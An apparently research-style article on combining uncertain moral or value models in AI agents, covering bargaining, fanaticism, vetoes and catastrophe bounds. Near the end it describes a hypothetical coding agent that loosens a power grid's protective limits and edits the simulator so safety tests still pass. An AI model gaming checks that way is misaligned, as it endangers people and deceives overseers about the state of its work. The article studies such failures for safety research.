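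Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose a partial remedy for a related problem. In one of their examples, a grant-maker receives an application to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. Another application is better on one theory and no worse on the other, so the rat application should not affect the choice among the rest. But its terrible score can change that choice by moving the disagreement point. They therefore suggest setting the disagreement point by the lowest scores among only those options that no other option beats in this way. That would not help in the river basin, where the diversion is the best option on three models.

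Bargaining is therefore cautious only if its disagreement point is cautious. Developers who choose doing nothing as that point get most of the protection of a veto, but also its weakness when the existing arrangement is a disaster.

### Rewarding a wish to harm others

A random draw has a more disturbing consequence when the delegates represent people. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that a very powerful AI could act on the wishes everyone would have if they knew more and had thought longer. One suggested way to resolve the remaining disagreements is a moral parliament with a delegate for each person. Critics have objected that such a parliament would reward people for wanting others to suffer.

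Imagine that one delegate in 100 represents fanatics who sincerely believe that everybody else deserves the worst punishment possible. The other 99 want to live in peace. A milder punishment is also available, with these scores:

| Outcome | The 99 | The fanatic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Peace | 0 | 0 |
| Milder punishment | −10 | 1.5 |
| Worst punishment | −10,000 | 100 |

Without a deal, the delegates expect a 1 percent chance of the worst punishment, which gives the 99 an expected score of −100 and the fanatic 1. Both sides do better if everybody votes for the milder punishment, which scores −10 for the 99 and 1.5 for the fanatic. The 99 could try to split their votes between peace and the milder punishment, but the fanatic would refuse any deal that gave the milder punishment less than a two-thirds chance, so the milder punishment would still win the final count. Almost everybody is punished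 although 99 percent of the delegates wanted peace. The worse the fanatic's favourite outcome is for the others, the more they will give up to avoid it.

The same mechanism can reward hatred even when nobody is punished. Someone who wants to hurt others, but will accept a larger share of resources instead, can get more resources the more harm he wants to do.

Bostrom anticipated part of this problem. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes a follow-up comment in which he stipulates that the delegates should not engage in blackmail, though he had no full definition of it. A ban on blackmail would not obviously help here, because the fanatic isn't threatening to do something he would rather not do. He plans to vote for what he thinks is right, and the others offer him concessions to vote for something else.

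One reply is that the example depends on scores with no lower limit. If nothing could score below −20 for the 99, a 1 percent chance of the worst outcome would lower their expected score by only 0.2 points, and they would not accept a punishment that lowered it by 10. The critics answer that a very capable AI could devise something far worse than the milder punishment, whatever that was, and that one fanatic in 100 is too many to dismiss as a remote possibility. A limit on the scores reduces what the fanatic can extract, but how much depends on where someone sets the limit.

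Others have suggested extra rules, such as requiring each person's consent to be part of an outcome, or letting people have themselves erased from others' memories. The critics doubt that erasing memories would satisfy fanatics whose moral views demand that people be punished whether or not the fanatics remember them. They prefer a rule that the AI should ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of the AI considering it. This rule would give each person a limited veto and remove the fanatics' bargaining power, but somebody would have to decide whom each preference is about, which can be difficult because a plan to flood a valley, for example, also concerns everybody who lives there.

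A different disagreement point would also solve the problem. If the delegates get peace when they fail to agree, the 99 have no reason to accept any punishment. But every delegate can then block changes that almost everyone else wants, which is the original difficulty with vetoes.

### Bundles and coin tosses

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objections concern Nash's solution itself, whatever the disagreement point. One is that the result depends on how the agent groups its decisions. Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in two theories. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one and strongly favours the money going to extinction risk. The common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless and is strongly opposed to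 killing. The combined scores, with the utilitarian theory's first, are:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision with four options, a bargain can settle each issue in favor of the theory that gives it more weight. She lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. If she takes the decisions separately, and starts each from the lowest scores, there is nothing to trade, and under Nash's solution she tosses a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the expected score is 0 on both theories. The expected-value rule picks the combination that scores 9 on both whether she takes the decisions together or separately, as long as the theories treat the two issues as independent.

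An AI that acts thousands of times a day can't treat its whole future as one decision, so its developers would have to decide which actions each bargain covers. The theory provides no rule for this. An agent that bargains over each action separately could miss even trades that would be improvements according to all its models.

The other objection is about the kind of compromise Nash's solution favours. James is dividing a charitable budget between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare, and is torn between two theories, each strongly favouring a different cause. Many people in his position want to split the money. If each dollar given to a cause does as much good as the last, the expected-value rule never ranks a split above both extremes, but Nash's solution can. With the lowest scores as the disagreement point and 60 percent confidence in the theory favouring poverty relief, James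 would give 60 percent of the money to that cause.

But he could equally well give all of it to poverty with 60 percent probability, and otherwise all of it to animals. On each theory, this gamble has the same expected score as the split, so the product is the same too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy to leave the whole sum to chance. These people seem to want a compromise because it is safe. Nash's solution doesn't take that safety into account, because each model has already averaged over chance before the bargaining starts. The solution can therefore favour an action with a chance of a terrible result on every model, provided the expected scores are well balanced.

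Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the expected-value rule, one that puts the theories on a common scale by equalising the spread of their scores. They think the best defence of bargaining is that it gives less influence to improbable theories under which the stakes are enormous, although such theories can still sway the result.

The coin-toss objection is serious for an agent that uses lotteries, but a developer can forbid lotteries. The problem of grouping decisions is harder to avoid, because trading across decisions was the main attraction of a parliament.

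### Voting agents in trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested related ideas in simple learning agents. They built small grid worlds based on the trolley problem and gave their agents two moral theories. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes.

Their first method, Nash voting, is named after the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory has a budget of votes to cast for or against actions over a whole episode. The agent weights the votes by the theories' probabilities and takes the action with the highest total. Reinforcement learning trains each theory's voting strategy in competition with the other's.

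In an episode with a single decision, the more probable theory always won, however many people were on the track, because neither theory had any reason to save votes and both used them all. When each episode contained two trolley problems, and the theories did not know the stakes of the second in advance, they saved some votes if the first mattered little. This made the agent somewhat sensitive to the stakes, as advocates of a parliament would hope.

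Nash voting did worse at compromise. In a second version of the problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing and let it hit *X* people:

| | Push the man | Switch tracks | Do nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is a sensible compromise when *X* is large and the theories are about equally probable, but apart from minor artefacts, the agents never chose it. Instead, the outcome was the option favoured by whichever theory had even slightly more weight. The agents occasionally switched tracks if they had trained without knowing which opponent they would face, so part of the problem was that each could predict the other's votes too well.

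Nash's bargaining solution handles this case better. Suppose *X* is 5, the theories have equal weight, and bargaining starts from the lowest scores. Switching then gives both theories a gain of 3, while each of the other options gives one of them nothing. The failure comes from competitive voting without binding agreements, so it doesn't show that bargaining can't find compromises. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest, but did not test, that a theory might create high-stakes situations for its rival in order to drain the rival's budget. This would be similar to the fanatic's advantage, but milder.

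Their second method applies variance voting to each theory's estimates of long-run value, which leaves no room for tactical votes. Agents using this method switched tracks when the two theories had similar weights. But adding a "doomsday" button, which scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, often changed the agent's choice from switching the trolley to doing nothing. Neither theory favoured pressing the button, but it took up so much of the utilitarian theory's spread that the theory had little influence left for anything else. The same thing happened to the nature model's smaller scores after rescaling. The button did not affect Nash voting.

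Nash voting was also sometimes unstable during training, and a few grid worlds from 2021 are weak evidence about today's AI systems. The experiments are most useful for showing that "let the theories vote" is an incomplete instruction, since the two methods fail in different situations even with the same theories and weights.

### What people regard as a good compromise

Moore and colleagues tested whether people prefer adding scores or multiplying them. They asked participants in the United States to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by 1 dollar for one group and 101 dollars for each of the other two, while another would cut it by 51 dollars for every group. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger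 product (132,651 against 10,201).

In each of four conditions, the main experiment collected 216 responses to scenarios where the two rules disagreed. Without charts, 116 responses matched the product, 37 matched the sum, and the rest were for the third proposal. In the conditions with charts, 145 to 165 matched the product and 24 to 38 matched the sum. People favored the product even when the only chart represented the sum, as the total area of the bars. They also preferred the product to maximin and to a sum with a penalty for inequality.

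The results without charts are less reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses chose it, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. With charts, 85 to 100 did. Where the rules disagreed, OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But where they agreed, it often did no better than chance, so it was probably not following either rule.

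These results support Nash's solution as a description of what people call a compromise between groups. They are weaker evidence about an agent that is unsure which moral theory is true, because fairness is a reason to share benefits with a group of patients but not with a false theory. Every proposal also left every group better off, so the study did not test how people would respond to something like the diversion, with large gains for most and a disaster for one.

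The choice of rule may rarely matter. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing collections of moral judgements. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5 percent) from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists the values for and against an action, and in 89 of 12,600 (about 0.7 percent) from the Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars. An AI that makes millions of decisions would still meet many such cases, and they are the ones where one party has the most to lose if the AI uses the sum.

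### Parliaments inside AI systems

Language models can now simulate the delegates' arguments in words, without first scoring every option. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, suggests that a moral parliament has several advantages over building fixed values into an AI. The system could adapt as values change, favour compromise over fanaticism, and let people see how it reached its decisions. The last advantage depends on whether the debate people read actually determines the system's choice.

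Simulating a negotiation for every decision would be slow. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that an AI should treat what ideal bargainers would agree to as the standard of what is right, but use faster methods where they are good enough. In one of its prompts, a language model is supposed to weigh accuracy against computing effort when choosing between applying a simple, concrete rule, such as "don't lie", and working out what rational bargainers would agree to. The model therefore has to recognise the unusual cases in which a familiar rule would give the wrong answer, which may be where it most needs the negotiation.

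A single model that writes every delegate's lines can also misrepresent all of them in the same way. If it doesn't account for why the diversion would be so bad for nature, its nature delegates will concede too easily, and their agreement won't be evidence that the plan is safe.

Other recent systems use several moral theories without letting them bargain. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) can rank theories by priority, so that any advantage on a higher theory outweighs every advantage on a lower one. In its running example, a utilitarian theory favours stealing insulin and an absolute theory favours waiting. When the two have equal priority, the planner compares how well each choice could be defended in hindsight across the possible outcomes. The planner doesn't need a disagreement point, but strict priority rules out trades even when the higher theory would have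 to give up very little.

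## The expected-value view: weigh the models and add no special caution

The expected-value rule selects the action with the highest weighted average value across the models, with no veto, threshold or disagreement point. In the river basin, that action is the diversion. Defenders of the rule argue that every more cautious rule is inconsistent in some way, and that the average already includes as much caution as the agent has reason for.

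### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for averaging is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. A blog post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, restates it for a powerful AI that combines people's preferences. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the proposal to base such an AI's goals on everyone's better-informed wishes.) For value models, the assumptions are:

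- Every model, and the agent itself, obeys the expected-utility axioms. These are completeness, independence, continuity and transitivity, which means that ranking A above B and B above C requires ranking A above C.
- If every model ranks one option above another, so does the agent. Economists call this the Pareto condition.
- There is at least one pair of options that all the models rank in the same order.

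It follows that the agent maximises a weighted sum of the models' scores, with some fixed set of weights.

The proof starts with two lotteries, A and B, that every model scores equally, and two others, C and D, where every model scores C higher. If A is mixed with a small chance of C, and B with the same small chance of D, every model scores the first mixture higher. The agent therefore prefers that mixture, however small the chance, so by continuity it can't prefer B to A. Swapping C and D shows that it can't prefer A to B either, so it is indifferent between them. The agent's utility therefore depends only on the models' scores.

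If a fair coin decides between any two options, each model's expected score is halfway between its scores for the two, and the agent's expected utility is halfway between its utilities for them. The same reasoning works for any other odds, and only a weighted sum of the models' scores (plus a constant) behaves this way.

Each cautious rule must therefore break an assumption. Maximin breaks independence, because it can rank a coin toss above both its possible results, as it did for the firefighting robot. Nash's bargaining solution can do the same. Robust satisficing breaks the Pareto condition. At a threshold of 10, it gives doing nothing and repairing the canals the same total of 0, though all four models prefer the repairs.

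A commenter on the blog post gives an example that applies to vetoes. Two people want incompatible things, and each scores 1 for getting their way and 0 otherwise. Without the AI they would fight, each with a 30 percent chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither worse off can't side with one of them, but it can toss a coin, which gives each an expected score of 0.5. It therefore ranks the toss above both of its possible outcomes, which violates independence.

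Fairness can justify that preference when the models stand for people, but not when they are rival theories.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, Riedener (2020) proves a similar result for an agent that is unsure which theory of value is true. There, the exchange rates between theories follow from facts about which options are better given the agent's uncertainty. The result covers only theories that obey the axioms, so it excludes any theory on which a duty outweighs any amount of benefit, however large.

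A developer can therefore change the weights to add caution without breaking the axioms. If the nature model's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and the others shrink in proportion, the city upgrade beats the diversion by 20.3 to 20.2. But if the weight is supposed to be a probability, it should rise only when the model becomes more credible.

### Harsanyi's case against maximin

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, a review of John Rawls's theory of justice, Harsanyi (1975) imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she has to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she must stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity, because a bad possibility determines the choice however improbable it is.

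The example doesn't apply to an agent that averages over accidents within each value model before taking the minimum across models. The diagnosis still applies to the models' weights, because maximin ignores them.

Rawls objected to using probabilities that no evidence supports. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using them. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays 100 dollars if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays 100 dollars if the candidate loses. Whichever bet you take, you act as if that result were at least 50 percent likely. Similarly, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst case were almost certain. In the river basin example, an expected-value agent would repair the canals only if it were more than about 97 percent confident in the nature model.

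Harsanyi also criticizes maximin as a rule for treating people fairly. In his example, a doctor has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer, and the drug would extend their life by only a few months. Maximin gives priority to whoever is worst off, so the doctor must treat the cancer patient. Even when the models stand for people, then, maximin can require giving up a very large benefit to one person for a small benefit to another.

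### Turning down a series of gains

Breaking the axioms can also make an agent do worse on every model. Suppose the river-basin agent must decide whether to raise the dam this year and whether to restore a large wetland next year. The wetland takes up farmland, which lowers the score on each of the other three models by one point.

| | Welfare | Fairness | Rights | Nature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
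| Raise the dam | 30 | 20 | 10 | −2 |
| Restore the wetland | −1 | −1 | −1 | 12 |
| Both | 29 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that takes each decision separately, using maximin or a zero-tolerance veto, rejects the dam because of the nature model and the wetland because of the other three. It ends up with neither project, though doing both is better than doing neither under all four models. The expected-value rule accepts both, since their weighted averages are 19.8 and 0.3. If every model gives one series of choices a higher total than another, so does the weighted sum. When one choice doesn't affect the options in the next, taking the highest average each time also gives the highest total.

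A cautious agent could avoid the loss by planning both years together, but this isn't enough when the available project depends on chance. Suppose the government will fund only one of the projects, each with a 50 percent chance, and the agent then decides whether to go ahead. A plan to accept either project has expected scores of 14.5, 9.5, 4.5 and 5, so it is the better plan under all four models. But once the government announces its decision, maximin and the veto rule both reject the funded project, whichever it is.

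The agent would have to commit itself in advance, which philosophers call resolute choice. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) sees no reason why a plan made at one privileged moment should bind the agent later, or why options that are no longer available should affect its choice. These objections may trouble developers less, because they can build in the commitment, but they would have to decide in advance which future choices it covers.

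### Caution inside the average

How reckless the expected-value rule is depends on the scores it uses. The diversion wins because the nature model scores it at −500. If that score were below −554.5, the city upgrade would win. If it were below −760, the diversion's average would be negative, so it would rank below doing nothing. If losing the river's wildlife is worse than −500 suggests, defenders of the rule would correct the score. They would say that adding a veto to an accurate score counts the same harm twice.

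The rule also gives the agent a strong reason to investigate before it acts. Suppose the weights are probabilities and a study could establish whether the nature model is right. If the model is right, the agent would repair the canals, which scores 1 on that model. Otherwise it would divert the river. Its expected score would then be 40 + 24 + 12 + 0.1 = 76.1, compared with 26 without the study. The agent should therefore do the study even if the resources and time it takes lower the expected score by up to 50.1 points.

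All of this depends on the scores being accurate and honestly reported, and nobody can measure the value of a river precisely enough to tell −554 from −555.

### Fanaticism

If large stakes can outweigh a low weight, a model that is almost certainly false can control the agent's choices, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Criado and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with another firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room. Four people live in the left room, and there is a 50 percent chance that they are home. A utilitarian theory with a weight of 0.99 scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, because going left saves two people on average instead of one. A theory of absolute duties, with a weight of 0.01, scores them −10,000 and −1,000, because the robot can see someone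 in immediate danger on the right. The weighted averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right.

A defender can reply that the rule should work this way, just as engineers close a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, even though it would probably stand. But engineers can estimate how many people a collapse would kill, while nobody can check whether violating the duty is 9,000 times as bad as losing one life.

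Szabo and colleagues define this worry formally. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, it is possible to add theories with a total weight of at most *k* that determine the final ranking. The added theories must produce that same ranking on their own, and it must differ from the ranking the original theories produced. The worst rules are *k*-fanatical for every *k*, however small, and they prove that these include the expected-value rule and maximin.

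The proof for the expected-value rule is easy to reproduce in the river basin example. Suppose we add a fifth model with a weight of 0.001 that scores the five actions 0, 30,000, 60,000, 90,000 and 120,000, in any order. After weighting, these scores are at least 30 points apart, while the original averages differ by at most 26, so the agent now ranks the actions in the same order as the fifth model.

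The paper proposes two remedies. For each action, a trimmed mean drops the models that give the lowest scores, up to a total weight of *k*, and those that give the highest scores, up to the same weight, then averages the rest. It is immune to fanatical theories only if their total weight is at most *k*. The weighted median, which uses the middle score, is completely immune. Both the median and a trimmed mean with *k* at 0.1 send the robot to the left room.

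The drawback of trimming and of using the median is that the agent becomes less sensitive to the stakes. Once one theory has more than half the weight, the median depends only on that theory, and Szabo and colleagues suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise. In the river basin, trimming 10 percent removes the nature model from the score of every plan, and the diversion wins. The diversion also wins on the median, scoring 80 to the dam's 20. Neither result would change if the nature model scored the diversion at minus a trillion, so both methods discard a low-weight model's sound warnings along with its fanatical ones.

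### Weights that depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil, two of the same researchers, later questioned whether the weights should be fixed, pointing out that a theory can be more reliable in some situations than in others. In their burning hospital, the case for saving the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which a small robot with little time can't predict well. They therefore multiply the utilitarian theory's weight by 0.1 when scoring that option, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Starting from 0.6 for the utilitarian theory and 0.4 for the theory of duties, the weights become about 0.13 and 0.87. They stay the same for the patient's room.

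But once the weights differ between options, the expected-value rule can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In another version of the case, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 under one utilitarian theory, and they score 4 and 3 under a second, which is partly based on rules. Both theories favour the insulin. With the adjusted weights, the insulin gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the patient gets 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the rule chooses the patient.

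Szabo and Modgil accept this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. However, it violates the Pareto condition, which Harsanyi's theorem depends on. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* constructs a similar reversal by counting women's preferences double on breast cancer and men's double on prostate cancer. The commenter takes it as a reason not to build an AI this way. It seems safer to keep the weights fixed and correct the scores. If the robot can't tell how long the blockade will last, the utilitarian theory's expected score for the insulin should reflect that.

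Szabo and Modgil leave fanaticism to future work. Reducing a theory's weight tenfold would do little if its stakes were 10,000 times larger than its rivals'.

### Rescaling or capping the scores

Other replies to fanaticism change the scores. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) considers limiting the scores and normalising them. Variance voting, proposed by MacAskill and colleagues, is one form of normalisation. It would send the robot to the left room because, with only two options, rescaling makes each theory's preference equally strong, so the theory with more weight wins.

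Rescaling also shrinks real catastrophes, as when it turned the nature model's −500 into −2.5. And it can lead to a plan that is worse on every theory, as a case from Gustafsson shows. An agent is equally confident in two theories and expects a new argument to raise its confidence in one of them, say to 60 percent, but doesn't know which. It will then choose between an option that scores 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option that scores 4 on both. After rescaling, the agent always follows the favoured theory, so it takes the first option. If a theory is true, the argument has a 60 percent chance of favouring it, so this plan has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory, compared with 4 for the other option.

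Gustafsson adds that introducing a duplicate of an existing option can change the variances and therefore the choice. Comparing all possible options instead of only the available ones doesn't fix this, because some theories have no highest or lowest possible score, which can leave the variance undefined.

Capping the scores is simpler. If every score must lie between −100 and 100, a model with a weight of 0.001 can change the difference between two actions' averages by at most 0.2 points. But the cap also raises the diversion's nature score to −100 and its average from 26 to 66. If the cap applies to each outcome, it can also make the agent reckless about large losses. A certain loss of 200 counts as −100, while a 50% chance of losing a million counts as only −50, so the agent takes the gamble.

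### The power to choose and the power to block

A zero-tolerance veto also gives great power to models with tiny weights, and they don't even need high stakes to use it.

But a veto can only block an option. Suppose a fifth model with a weight of 0.001 scores the diversion at a million and everything else at 0. Under the expected-value rule, this adds 1,000 points to the diversion's average, and the agent diverts the river even if the nature model scores that at −5,000. Under the veto rule, the nature model's veto still rules out the diversion. A fanatical model's veto can at most keep the agent at the default. That is a small loss if the default is nearly as good as the alternatives, but a disaster if the river already runs through the diversion.

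## Does cautious aggregation stop catastrophic actions?

A veto makes an agent safer only if it blocks the right actions. A short proof shows that it does if at least one value model is close to the true values and the default action is safe. Neither condition is easy to meet, and several formal results rely on weaker assumptions.

### The veto guarantee

Write *u(a)* for an action's score on the true values. Suppose that one model, *j*, is within *e* of the truth, meaning that its score for every action differs from the true score by at most *e*. Nobody has to know which model this is. If an action *a* passes the veto with tolerance *t*, model *j* scores it no more than *t* below the default *d*, so

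$$u(a) \ge s_j(a) - e \ge s_j(d) - t - e \ge u(d) - t - 2e$$

The action is therefore at most *t* + 2*e* worse than the default by the true values. The error counts twice because the model may overrate the action and also underrate the default. Suppose the tolerance *t* is 2 and the nature model is right to within *e* = 5 points. A plan that scores −2 on nature passes if doing nothing scores 0. But the plan's true score could be −7 and the true score of doing nothing could be 5, a loss of 12 points, which is the most the rule allows.

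The models can be fairly inaccurate and still prevent catastrophes. If a catastrophe means losing 100 points or more, a tolerance of 2 points is safe as long as at least one model is off by less than 49 points.

The true values may also be a mixture of the models. Suppose they are a weighted average with weights *λ*, which are non-negative and sum to 1. If *a* passes, every model's loss is at most *t*, so the average loss is too:

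$$u(a) - u(d) = \sum_i \lambda_i \big(s_i(a) - s_i(d)\big) \ge -t$$

The weights *λ* don't have to match the agent's own weights. If welfare, fairness, rights and nature all matter, but people disagree about how much, the veto works whatever the right weights are. The expected-value rule can fail if the agent's weights are wrong. For example, if the right weight for nature is 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the other models share the rest in their usual proportions, the diversion's true score is about −208.

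*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018) uses the same property of mixtures. Its agent plans against an imaginary adversary, who may pick any reward function that is consistent with what the agent knows. These functions form a convex set, and the adversary only has to consider the set's corners, because a mixture of reward functions is never worse for the agent than the worst function in it.

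The veto is for developers who think a good model is probably in the set but can't tell which one it is. If a developer knew which model was within *e* of the truth, she wouldn't need a veto, because the agent could maximise that model's score and end up at most 2*e* short of the best available action.

The proof also concerns expected scores. If a plan has a 1 percent chance of lowering nature's score by 5,000 points and otherwise raises it by 51, its expected score is 0.49, so it passes at zero tolerance. To limit the chance of disaster, a designer must have some model estimate that chance.

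### How the other rules compare

The table shows the largest loss each rule allows relative to the default, measured by the true values, if one model is within *e* of those values. For the expected-value rule, *w* is that model's weight and *G* is the largest gain over the default that any other model can assign.

| Rule | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Veto with tolerance *t* | *t* + 2*e* |
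| Maximin, with scores measured from the default | 2*e* |
| Bargaining from the default | 2*e* on average over the lottery |
| Robust satisficing by count | No limit |
| Expected-value rule | *G*(1 − *w*)/*w* + 2*e* |

Maximin does well here because it never picks an action that a zero-tolerance veto would exclude, provided scores are measured from the default. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) uses the same property for a planner that is unsure how its environment works. The planner looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over an existing policy. That improvement is never below zero, because the planner can always keep the existing policy.

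Maximin can lose this protection if scores are measured from any other point. After the earlier change that subtracted 1,000 points from all of the fairness model's scores, maximin diverts the river, because that option's lowest score, −920, is higher than any other option's lowest score. If the nature model is right, diverting the river loses 500 points.

Bargaining from the default has the same limit as maximin if the designer forbids lotteries. If lotteries are allowed, the limit applies only to the average outcome. A lottery that repairs the canals but might divert the river is acceptable under the nature model if the probability of diversion is at most 1 in 501. An agent that ran this lottery every day at the maximum probability would divert the river after 501 days on average.

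Robust satisficing by count doesn't limit how low the chosen action's true score can be, because it treats failures of any size alike. Adding a floor fixes this. If no model may score the chosen action below *F*, the action's true score is at least *F* − *e*.

Under the expected-value rule, the limit on the agent's loss depends on the accurate model's weight and on how large the gains are under the other models. If those gains are at most 100 points, the agent could lose up to 900 points when the accurate model has a weight of 0.1, and up to 99,900 when it has a weight of 0.001. A defender of the rule can answer that if the weights are well-calibrated probabilities, a model with a weight of 0.001 is right only once in a thousand times. And if the true values match the agent's weighted average of the models, the rule never causes a loss, and adding a veto can only prevent gains.

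*Be Considerate* (2021) describes a compromise in which an agent loses reward when its actions leave others with worse prospects than they had at the start, but earns nothing extra for improving them. The losses are averaged over the possible value functions. In the river basin, the penalty would be 50 points for the diversion and 0.2 for the dam. A large enough reward for the agent's own task could still outweigh the penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid a catastrophic action. The paper also considers using only the worst case instead of the average, to avoid rare disasters.

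### What counts as a catastrophe

These limits are all defined by losses relative to the default, whereas researchers usually measure performance from the best possible result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the usual measure can't distinguish a disaster from a good result that could have been better. Measuring from the worst possible result doesn't work either, because that is what a malicious agent would bring about. The usual worry about AI is closer to people cutting down a rainforest. They harm the animals without wanting to, and the animals would be worse off if people were trying to hurt them.

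Marklund and colleagues use two other reference points. The baseline value, *B*, is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, *O*, is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance *V* is *η*-catastrophic, for a number *η* between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta\, O + (1-\eta)\, B$$

A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, so *η* is tiny. At *η* = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. The main example is the computer game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city. Filling every cell of the map with a random block would destroy the city, which is terrible for the player. But it would almost certainly not produce the city she dreads most, in which every building looks like a giant spider.

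Rearranging the formula turns a catastrophe into a loss of at least *η*(*B* − *O*) against the baseline. If the default is to leave the agent switched off, a veto therefore prevents an *η*-catastrophe whenever

$$t + 2e < \eta\,(B - O)$$

In a small grid world that Marklund and colleagues work out exactly, *B* is about 7.8 and *O* is 0, so at *η* = 0.5 the left-hand side must stay below 3.9. Because *V* covers everything the agent does while deployed, *t* has to be a budget for the whole deployment, and the models have to score the cumulative effects of the agent's actions.

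### When no model is close enough

A model can agree with the true values almost everywhere and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine developers who can ensure that an agent's values differ from human values in at most a share *β* of all possible states of the world. Both sets of values run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, allowing one wrong state is enough for some value function that passes the developers' test to lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst possible state. If people do consider some states perfect, the number of errors needed is one more than the number of perfect states, as long as people assign at least three different values.

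Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches:

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are right in three settings out of four, but it causes a crash. The average error is 0.25, but the largest error, *e*, is 1, so the veto guarantee rules nothing out. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and an agent whose model is right about all but one of them could still choose the crash. Testing a model on random cases gives little information about *e*, because the agent looks for the highest score and may find the one case the test missed.

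A second model can help even if it is mostly wrong. If the default is to let both trains go straight, any model that scores the crash below the default by more than the tolerance will block it. The guarantee requires more than a low enough score for this one crash, because nobody knows in advance which disasters the agent will consider.

Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard an agent optimises. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from a top-scoring share of actions. With 20 switches and a 1 percent share, it would choose the crash about once in 10,486 tries, whereas a maximiser would choose it every time.

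In an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy explain why skill makes a slightly wrong objective dangerous. A humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained neural network would fall over. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to achieve it, and very few such arrangements would be good for people. They also describe a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent taking random actions would probably never get a change to the software approved.

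They also prove how much a developer would have to tell such an agent to make it safe. Let *I* be the information, in bits, that the agent's objective contains about the true one. Then safety requires

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D(v \,\|\, v_0)$$

Here *v* is the safety threshold, and *v₀* is roughly the value that results from optimising an unrelated goal. *D* measures how far apart the two are, and it grows without limit as *v₀* approaches zero. *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. For the coding agent, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the developer would need millions or billions of alternatives because most specific outcomes can't be attained.

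The theorem unrealistically assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. In practice, someone who knows that flooding one village is bad can infer that flooding the next is bad too. In a second version, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits required would still be enormous, because a whole group may be nearly as hard to reach as a single outcome. The result supports the mechanism more strongly than it supports any particular number of bits.

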